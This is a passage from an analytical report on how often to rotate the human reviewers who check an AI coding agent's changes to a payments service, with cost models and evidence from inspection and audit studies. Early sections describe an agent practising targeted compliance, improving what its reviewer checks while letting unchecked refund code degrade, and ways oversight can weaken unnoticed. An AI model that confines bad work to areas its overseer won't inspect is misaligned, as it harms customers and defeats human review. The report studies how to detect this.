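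The adaptation becomes harmful when it turns into targeted compliance, where the parts the reviewer checks improve while the parts nobody checks get worse. Suppose the agent's changes in the first ten weeks contain 20 faults of the kind the reviewer looks for and 10 in refund calculations, which the reviewer ignores. If the numbers in weeks 21 to 30 are 5 and 10, the agent has improved, even though the reviewer still misses the refund faults. If they are 5 and 18, the total has fallen from 30 to 23, but the number of faults reaching customers has nearly doubled, because the reviewer would have caught most of the first kind anyway.

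The unchecked work could get worse for ordinary reasons. A reviewer who always asks for small pull requests may receive one risky change split into four that look harmless. One who complains about long explanations may get short ones that leave out the agent's doubts. Mitchell and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine bad behaviour to that work.

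A retailer can test for this more directly than Jin and Lee could in Florida, because it can remove an agent's notes but they couldn't remove a restaurant owner's memory. It could give the agent the same 20 tasks with and without its notes about the reviewer, and have an engineer check the results without knowing which ones used the notes. If the refund code is worse with the notes, the adaptation is harmful.

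The notes also remain when the reviewer changes, so the person who takes over in week 31 gets an agent that still writes for the previous reviewer. Erasing all the notes would also erase the reason for keeping payment reference numbers for seven days. The team should therefore store project facts separately from one person's preferences, so that the new reviewer can keep the facts and decide which preferences to adopt.

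### Signs that checking has weakened

Mitchell and colleagues list several patterns a team could track, including shorter reviews, fewer disagreements and questions, and planted errors the reviewer misses. The table adds two that would show up on a long project. Each also has a harmless explanation.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Comments fall while later faults hold steady | The reviewer notices less | The remaining faults are harder to see |
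| Reviews get shorter although changes are as complex as before | The reviewer skims | The reviewer knows the code better |
| Rejections and questions become rare | The reviewer has stopped challenging the agent | The agent's work and explanations have improved |
| The reviewer misses more planted faults | Attention has dropped | The later faults were harder |
| A new reviewer's findings cluster where the old one never commented | The old reviewer had a blind spot, or the agent neglected that area | Most of the code is in that area |

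A drop in review comments is a good sign if the agent is improving, but in that case faults should drop too. To check this fairly, the team has to date each fault by the change that introduced it and track every change for the same length of time. Otherwise recent weeks will look good only because customers haven't yet run into the problems.

Clustering of faults also needs careful interpretation. If 60% of the payments code lies outside the areas where the old reviewer commented, a new reviewer should find about 60% of the faults there by chance, and rather more because the old reviewer has already caught faults elsewhere. This would show that the old reviewer had a blind spot, but not that the agent had adapted to it. To show adaptation, the project's history would need to show that faults in those areas became more frequent during the old reviewer's tenure.

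Some convenient measures of careful review are misleading. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who resolved a silent fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so more typing doesn't necessarily mean more careful review. Programmers' confidence was nearly useless for identifying missed faults. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. The 16 programmers who resolved one silent fault and missed another rated themselves almost a full point more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded.

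Planted faults give the most direct evidence, provided someone removes them before the code goes live. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, retraining or rotation, which would let the retailer change reviewers when attention drops instead of every ten weeks. But a fall from eight caught out of ten to five out of ten could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 40 planted faults before it and 40 after, which at one a week would take longer than the whole project.

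Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people start to work towards any measure their employer uses to judge them. A reviewer who knows that managers count comments can easily raise the count by adding comments about spacing.

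## The cases compared and a cost estimate for an agent project

Code review, audits, inspections and proofreading differ in how much a reviewer has to know before starting. The table lists the main cases, roughly from least to most knowledge required.

| Work under review | Context needed | Cost of a new reviewer | Effect of tenure on detection | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts by someone else (Levy) | Almost none | A few minutes' reading | Familiar readers find about 10% more planted errors | Strong for slips, but only in texts that take minutes to read |
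| Florida restaurants (Jin and Lee) | Little, since one list covers every kitchen | Mostly travel | New inspectors report 13% to 18% more violations | Strong for reports, with no check on which violations mattered |
| Clothing and toy factories (Short and colleagues) | Some | Unknown | Teams with a returning auditor report 4% fewer violations | Weak, barely distinguishable from no effect |
| Medical-device plants (*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*) | Moderate | At most $3,600 in travel per visit | Recall hazard is 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first | Moderate, an association backed by an outside check |
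| Company accounts, new lead partner (Gipper and colleagues) | High, but staff and files stay | 2.2% more hours in the first year | More old errors come to light after a change, while most other measures stay flat | Strong for hours, moderate for quality |
| Company accounts, new audit firm (Gipper and colleagues) | High, and nobody on the new team has it | About 11.5% more hours in the first year | Inspectors find more shortcomings in the new firm's first year | Moderate, because troubled clients switch more often |
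| Human-written code at Microsoft (Bosu and colleagues) | High | About five reviews of each file | Useful comments rise from a third of the total to two thirds | Moderate, a large sample that leaves out missed faults |
| Agents' code on GitHub (Zhong and colleagues, Farrag) | High | Unknown | Unknown | None on tenure |

### Do newcomers gain most where there is little to learn?

The inspection and software cases suggest that a fresh look helps most where the work needs little context. Newcomers did better at inspecting restaurants but worse at reviewing software at Microsoft. Audits fall in between, since a new lead partner can rely on the existing staff and files but a new firm has neither.

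Two of the cases don't fit the pattern. Proofreading needs the least context of all the cases, yet readers who already know the text do better at it. Inspecting a device plant takes more judgement than inspecting a kitchen, but repeat visits to device plants were associated with a clearly worse outcome.

Another explanation covers both exceptions. Inspectors may skip parts they have already passed, while the proofreaders had no reason to, since the errors could be anywhere. If so, a newcomer to the payments service would find more problems than the dedicated reviewer in old code that reviewer had approved, but no more in Friday's new changes, regardless of how much context the service needs.

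The cases can't settle this, because useful comments at Microsoft and reported violations in Florida measure different things. A company could test the two explanations on its own projects by planting three sorts of fault:

- **Visible in the new lines**, such as an amount that isn't in whole cents.
- **Visible only to someone who knows the history**, such as deleting the payment reference numbers after one day.
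- **Sitting in old, approved code**, such as the wrong exchange rate for refunds.

If the difference comes from context, newcomers should do better on faults in the new lines and worse on faults that depend on history. If it comes from returning to approved work, newcomers should do better mainly on the old code.

### Inputs for the payments service

This estimate compares the time reviewers spend learning a project with the time lost to missed faults, using hours as the easiest common unit. The time lost to a missed fault is the time people spend tracing it, repairing it and compensating customers, minus the time it would have taken to fix during review. Most of the inputs below are invented, so the results show how the tradeoff works and are not a forecast.

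| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 50, one each Friday | The running example |
| Time for one review | 6 hours | Invented |
| Context cost (c) | 20 hours | Invented |
| Faults in a week's changes | 3 | Invented |
| Share that a familiar reviewer catches | 60% | Invented |
| Share that a new reviewer catches | 69% | 15% more than 60%, from the middle of the Florida range |
| Cost of a missed fault | 40 hours | Invented |

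The audit figures give a rough check on the estimate of 20 extra hours for learning context. Fifty reviews of six hours each take 300 hours. If a new reviewer adds 2.2% to that, as a new lead partner does in an audit, the extra time is about seven hours. If the increase is 11.5%, as with a new audit firm, it is about 35 hours. The 20-hour estimate is near the middle of that range, but nobody knows whether software follows the same proportions.

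### If attention drops after the first review

In Florida, most of the decline came between an inspector's first and second visits. Suppose the same happens on the payments service, so that each reviewer brings a fresh-look benefit worth B hours at their first review and none afterwards. Each reviewer does T reviews before being replaced.

The project then needs 50/T reviewers. Each costs c hours to teach and gives back B hours, so together they cost (50/T) × (c − B). Dividing by the 50 reviews gives the net cost of rotation:

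cost per review = (c − B)/T

If B is larger than c, every new reviewer saves time, so the retailer should change reviewers every week. If c is larger, every change loses time and the retailer should make as few as possible. A ten-week rotation is never the best choice under this assumption, because if one change of reviewer saves time, so does the next.

A new reviewer catches nine percentage points more of the three faults in that week's changes, or 0.27 more faults. This is worth 20 hours only if each missed fault adds more than 20/0.27, or 74, hours of work. At 40 hours per missed fault, B is 10.8 hours, so each new reviewer adds a net 9.2 hours. Five reviewers would add 46 hours over the project, and 50 would add 460. At 100 hours per missed fault, B rises to 27 hours and each new reviewer saves a net seven hours.

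However, the 74-hour figure covers only faults in the new changes. A newcomer also reads old code while learning the project, as the reviewer who found the wrong exchange rate did. If each newcomer finds one old fault that would have wasted as many hours as any other, the total gain is 1.27 faults and the break-even point falls from 74 hours per fault to 16. A fair comparison would exclude any old faults that the dedicated reviewer would have found by spending the same 20 hours rereading.

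The gain from having a new reviewer check old code probably shrinks with each handover, since the first newcomer repairs the faults that are easiest to see. It also depends on how many faults have built up. Florida's kitchens showed almost no build-up, but kitchen staff eventually clean a dirty floor, while a wrong exchange rate stays in the code until somebody changes it.

### If attention keeps falling

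Suppose instead that reviewers get a little worse each week. The second review loses *a* hours more than the first, the third loses 2a, and so on. A reviewer who does T reviews loses aT(T − 1)/2 hours in total. Dividing by T and adding the cost of learning gives:

cost per review = c/T + a(T − 1)/2

A longer tenure spreads the cost of learning over more reviews but increases the losses. The total is lowest where lengthening the tenure by a little saves as much on learning as it adds in losses, which is where c/T² = a/2. The best tenure is therefore:

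T = √(2c/a)

With c = 20 and an invented a of 0.4 hours, the best tenure is √100, or ten reviews.

| Reviews per reviewer (T) | Learning | Losses from declining attention | Total hours per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 |

The interval only needs to be roughly right. Changing reviewers twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, adds one hour per review. Changing them every week adds about 16 hours, so under this assumption rotating too often is a worse mistake than rotating too rarely.

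If a is 0.4, the reviewer catches a third of a percentage point less each week. This decline is too small to notice from month to month, but it adds up to 16 points over 50 weeks. The formula works the same way whether the losses come from diminishing attention or targeted compliance, because it measures them only in hours lost.

Nobody has measured *a* for code review, but a rough estimate can come from the Florida inspection data. After the large first drop, reported critical violations fell by about 0.8% per visit. If a reviewer who catches 60% of faults declines at the same rate, their catch rate falls by roughly half a percentage point per review. At three faults a week and 40 hours per fault, *a* is then 0.58 hours, and the best tenure would be about eight reviews, or two months. But the inspectors' visits were six months apart. If attention declines with time rather than with the number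 of visits, the 0.8% drop is spread over 26 Friday reviews, and the best tenure becomes about 43 reviews, which is most of the project. The data support either tenure, depending on which assumption is used.

A reviewer may also bring a fresh look to the first review and then decline steadily. If c is larger than B, c − B then replaces c in the formula. With B at 10.8 hours and a at 0.4, the best tenure falls from ten reviews to about seven.

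### Faults that only project knowledge reveals

So far, newcomers have been at least as good as the dedicated reviewer at finding every sort of fault. That is wrong for the payments service, where only someone who knew about the three days of retries could see the danger in week 31. Call these context faults, and suppose that newcomers catch 20 percentage points fewer of them but nine points more of the rest. If p is the share of context faults, the newcomer's overall advantage in points is:

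9 × (1 − p) − 20 × p

The newcomer catches more faults overall only if p, the share of context faults, is below 9/29, or about 31%. Out of every 100 faults, the newcomer catches about six more if ten are context faults, but between two and three fewer if 40 are.

The 31% threshold favors newcomers because it covers only their first review. The fresh-look benefit may be gone by the second, while the lack of context lasts longer. Suppose the newcomer's 20-point disadvantage on context faults shrinks to 16 at the second review, then to 12, 8 and 4. The disadvantage totals 60 points over five reviews, against a single gain of nine points on the other faults. Newcomers then catch more faults overall only if context faults are under 9/69, or 13%, of the total.

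Context faults may also cost more than other faults, since they are the ones that tests miss. If they cost three times as much, the limit is again 13% even when the disadvantage lasts for only one review, and about 5% when it lasts for five.

No study has counted context faults in agents' code. The nearest figure is Farrag's corrected estimate that about 9% of review comments mentioned existing code outside the change, but this is a share of comments, not faults. If around 10% of faults were context faults, that share would be well below the generous limit but close to the stricter ones, so we can't tell from the available figures which reviewer finds more faults.

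Even a small share makes rotation harder to justify. At 10%, a newcomer's advantage at the first review falls from 9 points to 6.1, and a missed fault has to waste 109 hours instead of 74 for rotation to break even.

### What the mixed arrangements cost

A retailer has options besides one reviewer for 50 weeks or five reviewers for ten weeks each. The prices of the options below are based on the inputs above and some further guesses.

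**A dedicated reviewer with occasional visitors.** Every tenth week, up to week 40, a new visitor reviews the changes alongside the dedicated reviewer. Each visitor spends five hours learning one part of the service, such as refunds, and six hours reviewing, so four visits take 44 hours. The dedicated reviewer misses about 1.2 faults in a typical week. If the visitor catches 30% of those, each visit saves about 14 hours and takes 11. The visitor doesn't need to know the whole service because the dedicated reviewer is still there to catch context faults. A visitor who also reads old code may save more, though a fault that has been live for months has already caused some of its damage.

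Under **alternation**, each of the two reviewers spends an hour before every review reading what the other approved the week before. Learning takes 40 hours and catching up takes 49.

In **staggered replacement with shadowing**, two people take turns, but the retailer replaces one after week 17 and the other after week 32, so there is always a reviewer who knows the service. Each incoming reviewer shadows two Friday reviews, which takes 12 hours, and the outgoing reviewer spends four hours explaining. If this halves the remaining learning to ten hours, each handover takes 26 hours instead of 20, and the whole arrangement takes 141 hours, including the weekly catching up.

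**Written handover notes.** Reviewers rotate every ten weeks, and each spends half an hour a week writing down decisions and the reasons for them. Writing the notes takes 25 hours over the project. If the notes cut the time each later reviewer needs to learn the project's context from 20 hours to eight, they save 48 hours.

The table adds up these costs over 50 weeks, along with the hours lost because reviewers are no longer fresh. "Steady decline" uses a = 0.4, and "single drop" means that every review after a person's first loses 10.8 hours. The table leaves out the normal six hours of reviewing and, for now, newcomers' trouble with context faults.

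| Arrangement | Learning, catching up and extra work | Total with a steady decline | Total with a single drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated reviewer | 20 | 510 | 549 |
| Dedicated reviewer with four visits | 64 | 496 | 536 |
| New reviewer every ten weeks | 100 | 190 | 586 |
| New reviewer every ten weeks, with notes | 77 | 167 | 563 |
| Alternation | 89 | 329 | 607 |
| Staggered replacement with shadowing | 141 | 266 | 638 |
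| New reviewer every week | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The retailer would waste 37 hours by rotating reviewers every ten weeks if attention drops only once, but 320 hours by keeping the dedicated reviewer if attention declines steadily.

Context faults narrow that gap. If they are 10% of the total, at 40 hours each, a newcomer's weaker first five reviews add about seven hours, or 29 hours for the four additional newcomers. A retailer that is sure attention declines in one of these two ways should then rotate every ten weeks if it thinks the chance of a steady decline is above about one in five. If context faults are 30% of the total, that chance has to be above about one in three. Attention may also not decline at all, in which case rotation would take 80 hours, plus whatever the newcomers miss, and bring no benefit.

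The result for alternation depends most on the table's assumption that a reviewer keeps getting worse with each review, even with a week off in between, which researchers have barely tested. If the week off fully restored the reviewer's attention, alternation would take only 89 hours in either column, fewer than any other arrangement. The only support for such recovery is the uncertain result on alternation in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* and one small experiment with a two-week break in *The generation effect in reading and proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993). A reviewer's week off also wouldn't make the agent forget what that reviewer cares about, although the agent would have to satisfy two people instead of one.

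Shadowing looks expensive in the table because the table omits its main benefit. If shadowing removed a newcomer's whole disadvantage on context faults, it would save about seven hours per handover at a 10% share and about 14 at a 20% share, compared with the six extra hours it takes. The retailer therefore has more reason to pay for shadowing on a service that relies on many old decisions, such as payments, than on a set of help pages.

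The value of notes depends on how often people change. None of the studies in the table at the start measured how many hours handover notes save, so the 12 hours per newcomer is a guess. With four planned handovers, the notes save more time than they take to write if they save each newcomer more than about six hours. A dedicated reviewer has no planned handovers but could still leave. Among the audit clients Gipper and colleagues studied, a lead partner left before the five-year limit in about 8% of client-years. At that rate, notes would save the dedicated reviewer's project an average of about one hour of learning time a year, far less than the 25 hours they take to write. They would still be worth writing if they prevented one 40-hour fault, for example by reminding the reviewer in week 31 of what they approved in week 9.

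### Which input changes the answer most

The next table goes back to the case where attention drops once. It shows how much a missed fault must cost before a new reviewer pays for themselves, with one input changed at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Break-even cost of a missed fault |
|---|---|
| None | 74 hours |
| Context cost of 5 hours instead of 20 | 19 hours |
| Context cost of 80 hours | 296 hours |
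| Six faults a week instead of three | 37 hours |
| Context faults are 10% of the total | 109 hours |
| Each newcomer also finds one old fault | 16 hours |
| The reviewer reads only 30% of the changes | 247 hours |

Finding one old fault per handover changes the result more than cutting the context cost by three quarters. The retailer can also easily make such finds more likely by telling newcomers to read the oldest approved code first and ask about anything that looks odd.

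The last row matters because reviewers don't read everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests to AI research and development projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The share was typically eight percentage points lower where AI had helped, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the share was below 30%. Duma and colleagues found even less human review in their wider sample of agents' pull requests.

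If the payments reviewer reads 30% of the changes and faults are spread evenly, they see at most 0.9 of the three weekly faults, whether they are new or familiar with the project. A familiar reviewer catches 60% of the faults in the changes they read, so reading 80% of the changes instead would catch another 0.9 faults a week. The extra reading would take about three hours a week and save 36 hours. A newcomer would add 0.27 of a fault, once, and only if they read everything. A retailer whose reviewer skips most of the changes should have them read more before it considers rotation.

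The cost of a missed fault has the widest range of any input, and an average can hide most of that range. If 19 faults cost five hours each and one that charges customers twice costs 700 hours, the average is about 40 hours. Catching more of the 19 would reduce the total only slightly. If the 700-hour fault is a context fault, as in week 31, newcomers could find more faults than the dedicated reviewer but miss that one, and so cost the retailer more.

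### Measuring the inputs on a real project

A team can measure the time it takes to give a new reviewer context by asking the reviewer to log the hours spent learning and colleagues to log the hours spent answering questions. The colleagues' hours could be most of the total, as in audits. To estimate the time a missed fault takes, the team can add up the hours spent on past faults, including customer service, and take the average. The average is a better fit than the median because reviews are mainly for catching the rare faults that take the most time. To estimate the share of context faults, an engineer can check whether a competent stranger could have seen each fault that reached customers in the changed lines.

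Detection rates are harder to compare, because reliably distinguishing a 69% catch rate from a 60% one takes about 440 planted faults each for new and familiar reviewers. One project with three planted faults a week would need more than five years. A company with 20 agent projects could do it in 22 weeks by planting two faults a week in each project and splitting them evenly between new and familiar reviewers. In practice, it would need somewhat more faults, because results from the same reviewer aren't fully independent.

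Detecting a 20-point disadvantage on context faults would take only about 95 planted faults per group. A team should therefore test for this first, especially because a large disadvantage would rule out frequent rotation regardless of the other inputs. Writing good context faults takes effort, since the planter has to know the project's history well enough to contradict it.

A team can estimate detection rates without planting faults by having two people review the same sample separately. Suppose the dedicated reviewer finds 12 real faults in 20 old pull requests and a newcomer finds ten, with six faults on both lists. The dedicated reviewer caught six of the newcomer's ten, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. The newcomer caught six of the dedicated reviewer's 12, which suggests a rate of 50%. The estimated total is 12/0.6, or 20 faults. The two reviewers found 16 between them, which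 leaves about four that neither saw.

This calculation assumes that the two people find faults independently. But both will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher than 20 and both detection rates lower. The comparison between the two people is more reliable than the rates because both read the same code.

The newcomer may also have found some of the four additional faults because they were a second reader, not because they were new to the project. To separate the two effects, the team needs a third review of the same sample, by someone who has worked on the project for a long time. If that person also finds about four additional faults, the retailer benefits from having a second reviewer, whether or not that reviewer is new. Because these numbers are small, the team should repeat the comparison on several samples, with different people each time, before changing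 how it assigns reviewers.
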